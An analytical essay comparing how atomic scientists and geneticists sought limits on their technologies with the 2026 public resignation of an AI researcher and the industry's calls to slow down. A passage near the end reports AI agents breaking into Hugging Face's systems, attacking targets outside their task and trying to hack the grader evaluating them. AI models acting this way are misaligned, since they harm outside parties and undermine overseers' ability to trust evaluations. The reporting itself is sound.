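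Breit was in a better position than Szilard had been in 1939, and he offered authors eventual publication with the original date. But German troops were also overrunning France by then, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, so it is hard to tell how much Breit's position and offer mattered. Secrecy could also reveal that research was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that their scientists must be working on a bomb.

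### The letter to Roosevelt

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research from Germany, he was also trying to interest the American government in it. In July 1939 he worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and asked Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to help. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to deliver a letter to President Roosevelt in person. Einstein signed a letter dated 2 August that Szilard had drafted, but Sachs didn't deliver it until October.

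Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. At its first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Months of inaction followed, and according to *The Intellectual Migration*, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

Szilard then threatened to go public. In February 1940 he sent his reactor paper to a journal but asked it to delay publication, and Einstein told the White House that the paper would appear unless someone stopped it. The committee met again in April, and the money arrived. The threat may have helped, but the head of Columbia's physics department had also approached an admiral, who wanted a meeting for his own reasons. Szilard could make a threat that few private advisers can because he had an unpublished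 result that the government would want to keep secret.

The letter to Roosevelt helped start the American bomb programme by getting it a committee and its first money. Officials committed to building a bomb only in late 1941, after British scientists had calculated that one small enough for an aeroplane was feasible. That calculation probably persuaded them more than Einstein's name did. The physicists had acted out of fear of a German bomb, but the German project never came close to producing one. Szilard got much of what he asked for through private access, then spent the summer of 1945 trying to stop the government from using the bomb.

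### Warnings through official channels

By then Germany had surrendered, and the government was deciding how to use the bomb against Japan. On 1 June its advisory Interim Committee concluded that the government should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, completed a secret report urging the government not to do this.

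*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal to control the weapon. It also argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. The report estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

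James Franck, the group's chairman, took the report to Washington, but the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. The committee had also consulted four senior scientists with better access, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. They saw no demonstration likely to end the war. The Chicago scientists lost partly because officials had already made up their minds and partly because other scientists had given them different advice.

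Szilard next tried a petition to President Truman. An early version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. It got 59 signatures at the Chicago laboratory. Szilard then softened the demand to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

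Milder wording gained Szilard's petition a few more signatures. The scientists sent it to the president through the army, whose officers held on to it and then filed it as secret. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it never reached Truman or the secretary of war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had meanwhile been looking for a reason to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* includes his letter asking Winston Churchill's science adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen thinks they probably did this to retaliate against the signatories.

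The scientists' channel to the president clearly failed, since people who wanted to use the bomb controlled it. A better channel might not have changed the decision, because Truman wanted to end the war quickly and had advisers he trusted more. The scientists couldn't legally appeal to the public, and an appeal might not have helped them. The Franck Report had suggested that Americans might oppose using the bomb if they understood its effects, but 85% approved of the bombings in an August 1945 Gallup poll. Those people were judging an attack that seemed to have just won the war, so the poll doesn't show what they would have said in June.

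### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Once the bombings had revealed the weapon, scientists could discuss it openly. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a commission control of all atomic research. Military officers could have held the commission's top posts, and scientists who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison. Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted civilians in charge, more freedom to share research and, eventually, international control.

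The scientists with the most access to officials were the least alarmed by the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The opposition came mainly from staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had less access and so less to lose by annoying officials.

The House committee responsible for the bill planned only one day of hearings. After scientists protested, the committee added a second, at which Szilard testified. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, describes how the four main project sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The campaigners won over the League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and other civic groups, and they fascinated the press. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the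 army's security rules to force a showdown.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon, who had become an ally of the scientists, introduced a replacement on 20 December, and Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put five civilians in charge of atomic energy. The scientists lost on secrecy, because Congress added heavy penalties for revealing nuclear information, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken while McMahon's bill was before the Senate.

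Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes the scientists' public appeal to Oppenheimer's failure to persuade Truman in private. Oppenheimer told Truman that the physicists had blood on their hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". The meeting may explain why the new Federation of American Scientists asked the advertising industry for help in February 1946. But scientists were already organising against the bill when the two men met in late October, so the meeting can't explain the whole campaign.

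The campaign against the May-Johnson bill is the strongest case for public communication in either history, but the scientists had a lot of help. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* records that John Snyder, a senior official, gave Truman a critical analysis of the bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed it in the Senate, and later led the senators who made the House give up a military seat on the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress also had to pass some law because the army's wartime control of the atomic project couldn't continue indefinitely, whereas campaigners for AI laws have no such deadline.

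The physicists were also asking who should control the bomb at home, but most didn't want the government to give it up. The new civilian commission kept making nuclear weapons and later made far more powerful ones.

### The Baruch Plan

Controlling the bomb internationally was much harder. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer proposed a world authority that would own or manage the materials and plants needed to make nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, presented a version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no country could veto the punishment. Yoshua Bengio and others still bring up the proposal in arguments about AI.

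Baruch presented the plan in a public speech, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report on which he based it was already public. In America the scientists' federation published a book of warnings, *One World or None*, which sold about 100,000 copies. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement later, but the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says that neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months.

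On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote meant little, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

Baruch's insistence on ending the veto and the American nuclear tests in the Pacific that began two weeks after his speech may have made agreement harder. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that both men followed the talks closely, but it argues that this doesn't mean they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given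 up his own bomb. Stalin did not face the pressure from a legislature and voters that publicity could put on Truman.

### The geneticists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan in 1971 and telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Private influence between colleagues had worked on one laboratory, but by 1973 the technique was becoming easy enough for many others to use.

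Scientists at a conference that summer therefore voted to send their concerns to the National Academy of Sciences and publish them. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers, as a committee of the Academy, published a letter in *Science*. It asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

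About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing not to publish until the meeting ended. The scientists disagreed sharply about the danger, and lawyers warned them that they might be liable if someone fell ill. They agreed to match safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment. The riskier ones would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few would have to wait. Most work could then resume. NIH issued stricter guidelines in 1976, which laboratories had to follow to receive its funding.

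Critics objected that scientists had kept the decision to themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Journalists could report on Asilomar, but neither they nor the technicians and neighbours who might be exposed to an accident had a vote there. The organisers had also left off the agenda the subjects that biologists had the least claim to decide alone, biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

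The objection helped prompt the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hold heated public hearings in 1976 on a planned laboratory at Harvard and ask for a halt to the riskier experiments. A board of local residents without expertise in the subject studied the issue for several months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This is modest but useful evidence that ordinary people can learn a technical subject and reach a moderate decision. Scientists meanwhile lobbied against several bills in Congress that would have regulated the research, and none passed. Some of them had welcomed publicity for their warning but were much less enthusiastic about letting the public act on it.

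The pause probably held partly because it was short and covered only some experiments, many of the field's leaders had signed the letter, and most laboratories depended on public grants. The danger also turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can agree to a cautious delay while they study a risk, but not that they would have kept to it for ten years if the risk had proved serious.

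### Where the comparison with AI fails

The table compares AI with the earlier cases. The entries are approximate, and the last column counts only those whose refusal could have made a limit fail.

| Technology | Who controlled the work | Cost of taking part | Who had to agree to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939 | Universities and research institutes | Thousands of dollars | A handful of laboratories |
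| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Governments | About $2 billion for the wartime American project | Two hostile powers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | An ordinary research grant | Dozens of laboratories |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Mostly private companies | Billions of dollars | Several companies, and the American and Chinese governments |

The largest difference between AI today and genetics at the time of Asilomar is who owns the research. A biologist who stopped an experiment in 1974 lost some time and perhaps a discovery, while an AI company that stops training loses customers and investors. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but no public funder has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Genetics was already becoming commercial. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the main technique four months after the letter appeared,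 and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg later wrote that an agreement is much harder to reach once company scientists dominate a field.

Ownership also affects who may speak. In 1939 Szilard could decide whether to publish his paper, but by 1945 the government could imprison him for revealing what he knew. AI researchers today are somewhere in between. Their employers own most of their results and can fire them for a leak, but the researchers are free to express their fears in public.

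In one respect, AI's cost makes it easier to control than early fission research. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and he and a colleague needed one afternoon to detect the neutrons. No inspector could have found every laboratory capable of that. Governments could more easily trace the chips used to train frontier models, an approach similar to the Franck Report's proposal to ration uranium ore. But a company that has spent billions on chips has a strong reason to keep using them, and anyone who steals a trained model's files can run it for far less than it cost to make.

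The number of rivals matters most for a ban. The physicists of 1939 needed only one more important laboratory to join them, and it didn't. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, but it couldn't negotiate a limit with the Soviet Union, its one serious rival. AI has several leading companies in the United States and strong competitors in China. A law like the Atomic Energy Act could bind all the American companies, but binding the Chinese ones would take the sort of international agreement that Baruch failed to get.

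## What followed a public resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was taking his fears to the public, which the atomic scientists could not legally do in the summer of 1945. Axios reported that the announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, put the total at 169 million by 13 September. These figures include repeat views by the same people.

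Over the next twelve weeks, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, his main rivals agreed with him, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, and Anthropic delayed a large training run. This makes autumn 2026 the largest test so far of what an insider can achieve by going public. But the effect of Coxon's resignation is hard to isolate, because AI agents had broken into other companies' computers that summer and many people were already asking for a slowdown.

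### What Coxon and his colleagues told the public

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model develops its basic abilities. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He thought many OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace their work, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

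His thread was mainly testimony about what people inside the companies believe, which his colleagues could check but outsiders couldn't. He published no secret document and accused nobody of breaking a particular rule. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that racing would lead to that. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

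Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed it by the next day, in the reply where he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. That was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. He added that he considered the risk from present models low but feared a superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves.

The number was not very surprising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares it with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's answer is more alarming because it covered only ten years, while the survey questions set no such limit. The survey had already shown that experts saw a serious risk, but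 it was new for the person responsible for the problem at a leading company to say so about his own employer.

Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). These replies are the clearest effect of the resignation. Hubinger was answering Coxon directly, and probably would not have written the same thing that week if Coxon had left quietly.

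### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo records. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He did not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
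- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this sort are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

Amodei thought the pause campaigners requested in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn so much from existing models that an extra year or two, well spent, would greatly reduce the risk.

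Other company leaders replied quickly. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But neither endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would do little about Amodei's main worry, AI that helps build its own successors, because a company can use an unreleased model for that.

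### The accord and the delayed training run

Governments took up the subject later in September. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and announced talks with the leading companies, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Andy Burnham told the United Nations in New York that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's year leading the G20.

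On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists what each company is expected to have: internal controls on its models during training and use, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

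*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The effect can be this small because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and its competitors don't have to wait. Nobody can check the estimate directly, since it comes from a model of future progress, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the delay would postpone those capabilities by no more than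 a month.

### What was already under way

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and neither company knew at first. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

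Amodei gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He does not list the resignation as a reason. This omission proves little by itself, because a chief executive may not want to credit a departing employee with changing company policy, but other evidence also suggests that he had been moving in this direction for some time.

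In late July, Coxon had signed the AI company employees' letter asking for tools to slow development. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) attributes the letter to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. Altman said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill in Congress to ban superintelligence.

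Despite the earlier pauses, on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both before and after the resignation, company leaders were willing to talk about slowing down and to interrupt some work, but they kept building stronger systems.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. A company preparing to list has reasons to look responsible and must disclose its risks to investors. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But investors also want growth, so a share offering could have made the company either more or less cautious.

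The delay to OpenAI's share offering started before the public warnings could have caused it. Nolan reported on 9 September that the timetable had already slipped towards the following year. On 29 September Altman said OpenAI would delay the offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". His statement could easily look like a consequence of the resignation, but safety may have been part of the reason for the delay all along.

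The resignation probably contributed more to some of these events than to others. It very likely prompted Hubinger's statement. It may well have influenced the timing of Amodei's first essay, published four days later, but the proposals probably took longer than that to prepare. The link with the accord is weaker. Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By the time Anthropic delayed its training run, so much else had happened that nobody could isolate the effect of one thread.

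Coxon might also have influenced Anthropic through recruitment, without changing public opinion. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Coxon himself had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. If companies respond to why recruits turn them down, they should also worry about why an employee leaves, especially when senior colleagues agree with him.

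### What the polls asked

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) concludes that September's events moved public opinion. Testing that requires asking the same question before and after the events, which few pollsters did. The blog compares an October 2025 YouGov survey, which asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, with a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In the later poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

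The table includes two other American polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey for ABC News and The Washington Post.

| Poll of US adults | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
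| Public First, September 2026 | Destruction is almost certain, or the risk is significant or moderate | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Destruction is almost certain, or the risk is significant | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

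Either a third or nearly three quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI, depending on how the question is worded. The apparent rise from 53% to 63% means very little, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event they consider unlikely. Campaigners worried about AI and lobbyists who dismiss the risk could each cite an accurate figure from the same five weeks.

Quinnipiac repeated one question. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in mid-March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In the poll published after the resignation, the figure was 53%, so general opinion of AI had soured before September and barely changed afterwards. But a question about daily life is a poor test of Coxon's influence, because someone who has just become afraid of superintelligence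 may still find a chatbot useful at work.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two surveys alone can't show how much of the three-year rise among liberals came in the final month.

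### Whether people want a pause depends on the alternatives

In a Public First poll, 48% of Americans chose to pause the development of more advanced AI, while 31% chose to continue it. The poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and between 45% and 51% of people in each of the six countries favoured a pause. American politics therefore can't explain most of the support, though American voters were more divided by party. Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%.

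When Quinnipiac gave Americans four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over business as usual evidently prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought America had to develop it faster than China.

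Answers to other questions also favored slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The public's average position seems closer to Amodei's slower pace than to the temporary ban Coxon raised, but a slowdown is also vaguer than a ban, because people who want each new model delayed by a month and people who want it delayed by five years can give the same answer.

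In Britain, 37% of adults told Opinium that companies should pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed, and another 18% wanted development to stop. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* also reports that almost one in four had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 had done so.

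Only the last of these results suggests that the warnings changed behaviour. It is weak evidence, because people often misjudge why their habits changed, and some may have said what seemed sensible after weeks of alarming news. Usage figures from the companies would be a better test. SmarterArticles says behaviour did not change at all, and calls a London protest of about 300 people the most exact measure of the gap between belief and action. But that protest took place in February, so it can't show how people responded to warnings in September.

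### Why a three-point rise may be nothing

Reuters/Ipsos also found that the share of Americans who called AI's effect on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March. The September poll included 1,277 adults. The rise may not be an effect of Coxon's warning.

Chance alone makes polls of this size vary. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the August poll was as large as the September one, the standard errors are:

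- August: √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) = 1.34 percentage points
- September: √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 1.36 percentage points

Both polls contain some error, so the difference between them varies more than either result does. Its standard error is √(1.34² + 1.36²), or 1.91 points. Statisticians usually treat a change as more than chance only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3.7 points here. The rise was smaller than that, at 3 points.

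Even if public opinion had not changed, two polls like these would differ by at least three points about 12% of the time. But the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of just under one point to a rise of nearly seven, so the result doesn't show that opinion stayed still. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a three-point difference to be statistically significant, and more than that to detect a real three-point change reliably.

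Differences in wording can be much larger than this. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, which Ipsos also conducted, 57% called AI bad for society. Nearly everyone in that poll chose either good or bad, while half the people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 47% thought AI was bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. A careless reader could compare that with September's 39% and conclude that Americans had come to see AI more favorably over the year.

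The Reuters/Ipsos poll is better evidence of attention than of attitudes. It found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, a large audience for an argument about how fast to train models. But that figure includes people who had followed Amodei's essay and never heard of Coxon, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

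### Promises and binding rules

Americans were much more united about rules than about the level of risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the measures that followed that autumn were mostly voluntary. A separate Quinnipiac University poll from the day before, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI.

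| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | June | The White House used national security powers, so Anthropic had to comply |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Announced 3 September | None unless it becomes law |
| Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised from 12 September | None |
| White House accord | 29 September | None |
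| Order to call AI "Super Intelligence" | 29 September | Binds federal agencies |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | 30 November | None |

The only measure in the table that forced a frontier company to do something came almost three months before Coxon resigned. Trump signed a binding order about AI on the day of the accord, but it only governed what federal agencies call the technology.

Voluntary measures can still be useful. By the end of November, Anthropic had started to keep its main promise from September by beginning work with evaluators inside the company. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its four measures into law, and legislators can more easily require a practice that companies have already accepted.

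A promise is hard to keep once it becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its best-known one in February because of competitors it still faced in September. A company can wait six weeks if it expects to keep its customers. If a rival released a much better model during the wait, the company's directors and investors would have good commercial reasons to end it, and no law would stop them. Amodei concedes this in his own proposals by asking governments to make every frontier company accept evaluators and limits on its pace.

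The resignation, together with other events that autumn, changed what company leaders were willing to say and brought some real but reversible concessions. It had not produced a law by the end of November, but this is weak evidence that publicity failed, because twelve weeks is a short time for a legislature and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. The atomic scientists needed about ten months to get a law passed, even with a crisis, a sympathetic senator and a president willing to change sides.

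### Why this warning spread

Before Coxon, several researchers had left AI companies with public warnings. Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI's priorities. After Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, the companies did not start promising to slow down. Sharma and Coxon both left Anthropic, seven months apart, so the company's reputation for caution can't by itself explain the difference in response, though it probably made both departures more newsworthy.

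Coxon's message was much easier to repeat than Leike's or Sharma's. Leike had complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma about several crises at once. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers could understand that in a few seconds without knowing anything about how the companies work.

Recent events had also made it easier to believe that AI might escape human control. In February, people who heard this warning had to imagine how it could happen. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in the week of the resignation Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. Because these events had already shown that an AI agent might do something its makers never asked for, he only had to persuade people that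 a more capable one might do something much worse.

Current Anthropic employees, including the head of alignment science, then publicly agreed with him. A company can usually describe a departing critic as disappointed or badly informed, but Anthropic could hardly say that about someone in that position. Nolan identifies this public support as the main difference from earlier resignations. It probably affected the news coverage more than the initial sharing, since the thread had tens of millions of views within a few hours.

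Coxon's personal sacrifice also can't explain why so many people read his announcement early on. By resigning before he received any Anthropic shares, he made it hard for critics to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he disclosed these details in an interview with Axios on 9 September, when his announcement already had more than 115 million views. They may have helped people trust him afterwards.

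With only one case and so many differences, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Luck and X's recommendation system may have mattered too. Another researcher who resigns could copy the plain wording and ask colleagues beforehand whether they would confirm the claims, but couldn't control whether the news had recently covered something like the rogue swarm of AI agents, which was reported two months before this resignation.

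## Whether publicity provokes backlash or speeds the race

Jacob Coxon wrote his posts to persuade readers that AI companies should slow down, but an investor could read them and conclude that AI was about to become the most valuable technology in history. People who advise against publicity expect public warnings to have unintended effects like this, attracting new developers, splitting opinion by party and provoking well-funded opponents. They also fear that failed forecasts will use up the movement's credibility, and that a few frightened people will turn to violence. All of this has happened to some degree, so the question is whether working in private would have prevented it.

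### Warnings that attract builders

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote in a Twitter post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside the Overton window, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. digitalwalaindia's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been partly trolling, since Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. Altman also had an interest in presenting a fierce critic as one of his company's inspirations.

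Still, much of what Altman wrote fits the history. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a wealthy investor. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* counts it among the reasons for OpenAI's founding. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book. Both men took the danger seriously and responded by starting an AI company. In 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking for a pause and founded another AI company, xAI.

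It is much harder to say how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of these warnings. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that made neural networks popular came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, long before he worried about extinction. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. The warnings may have affected who led the field more than how fast it moved. Some people who fear AI consider that an improvement, because they had expected AGI to come from a company that had never thought about the danger.

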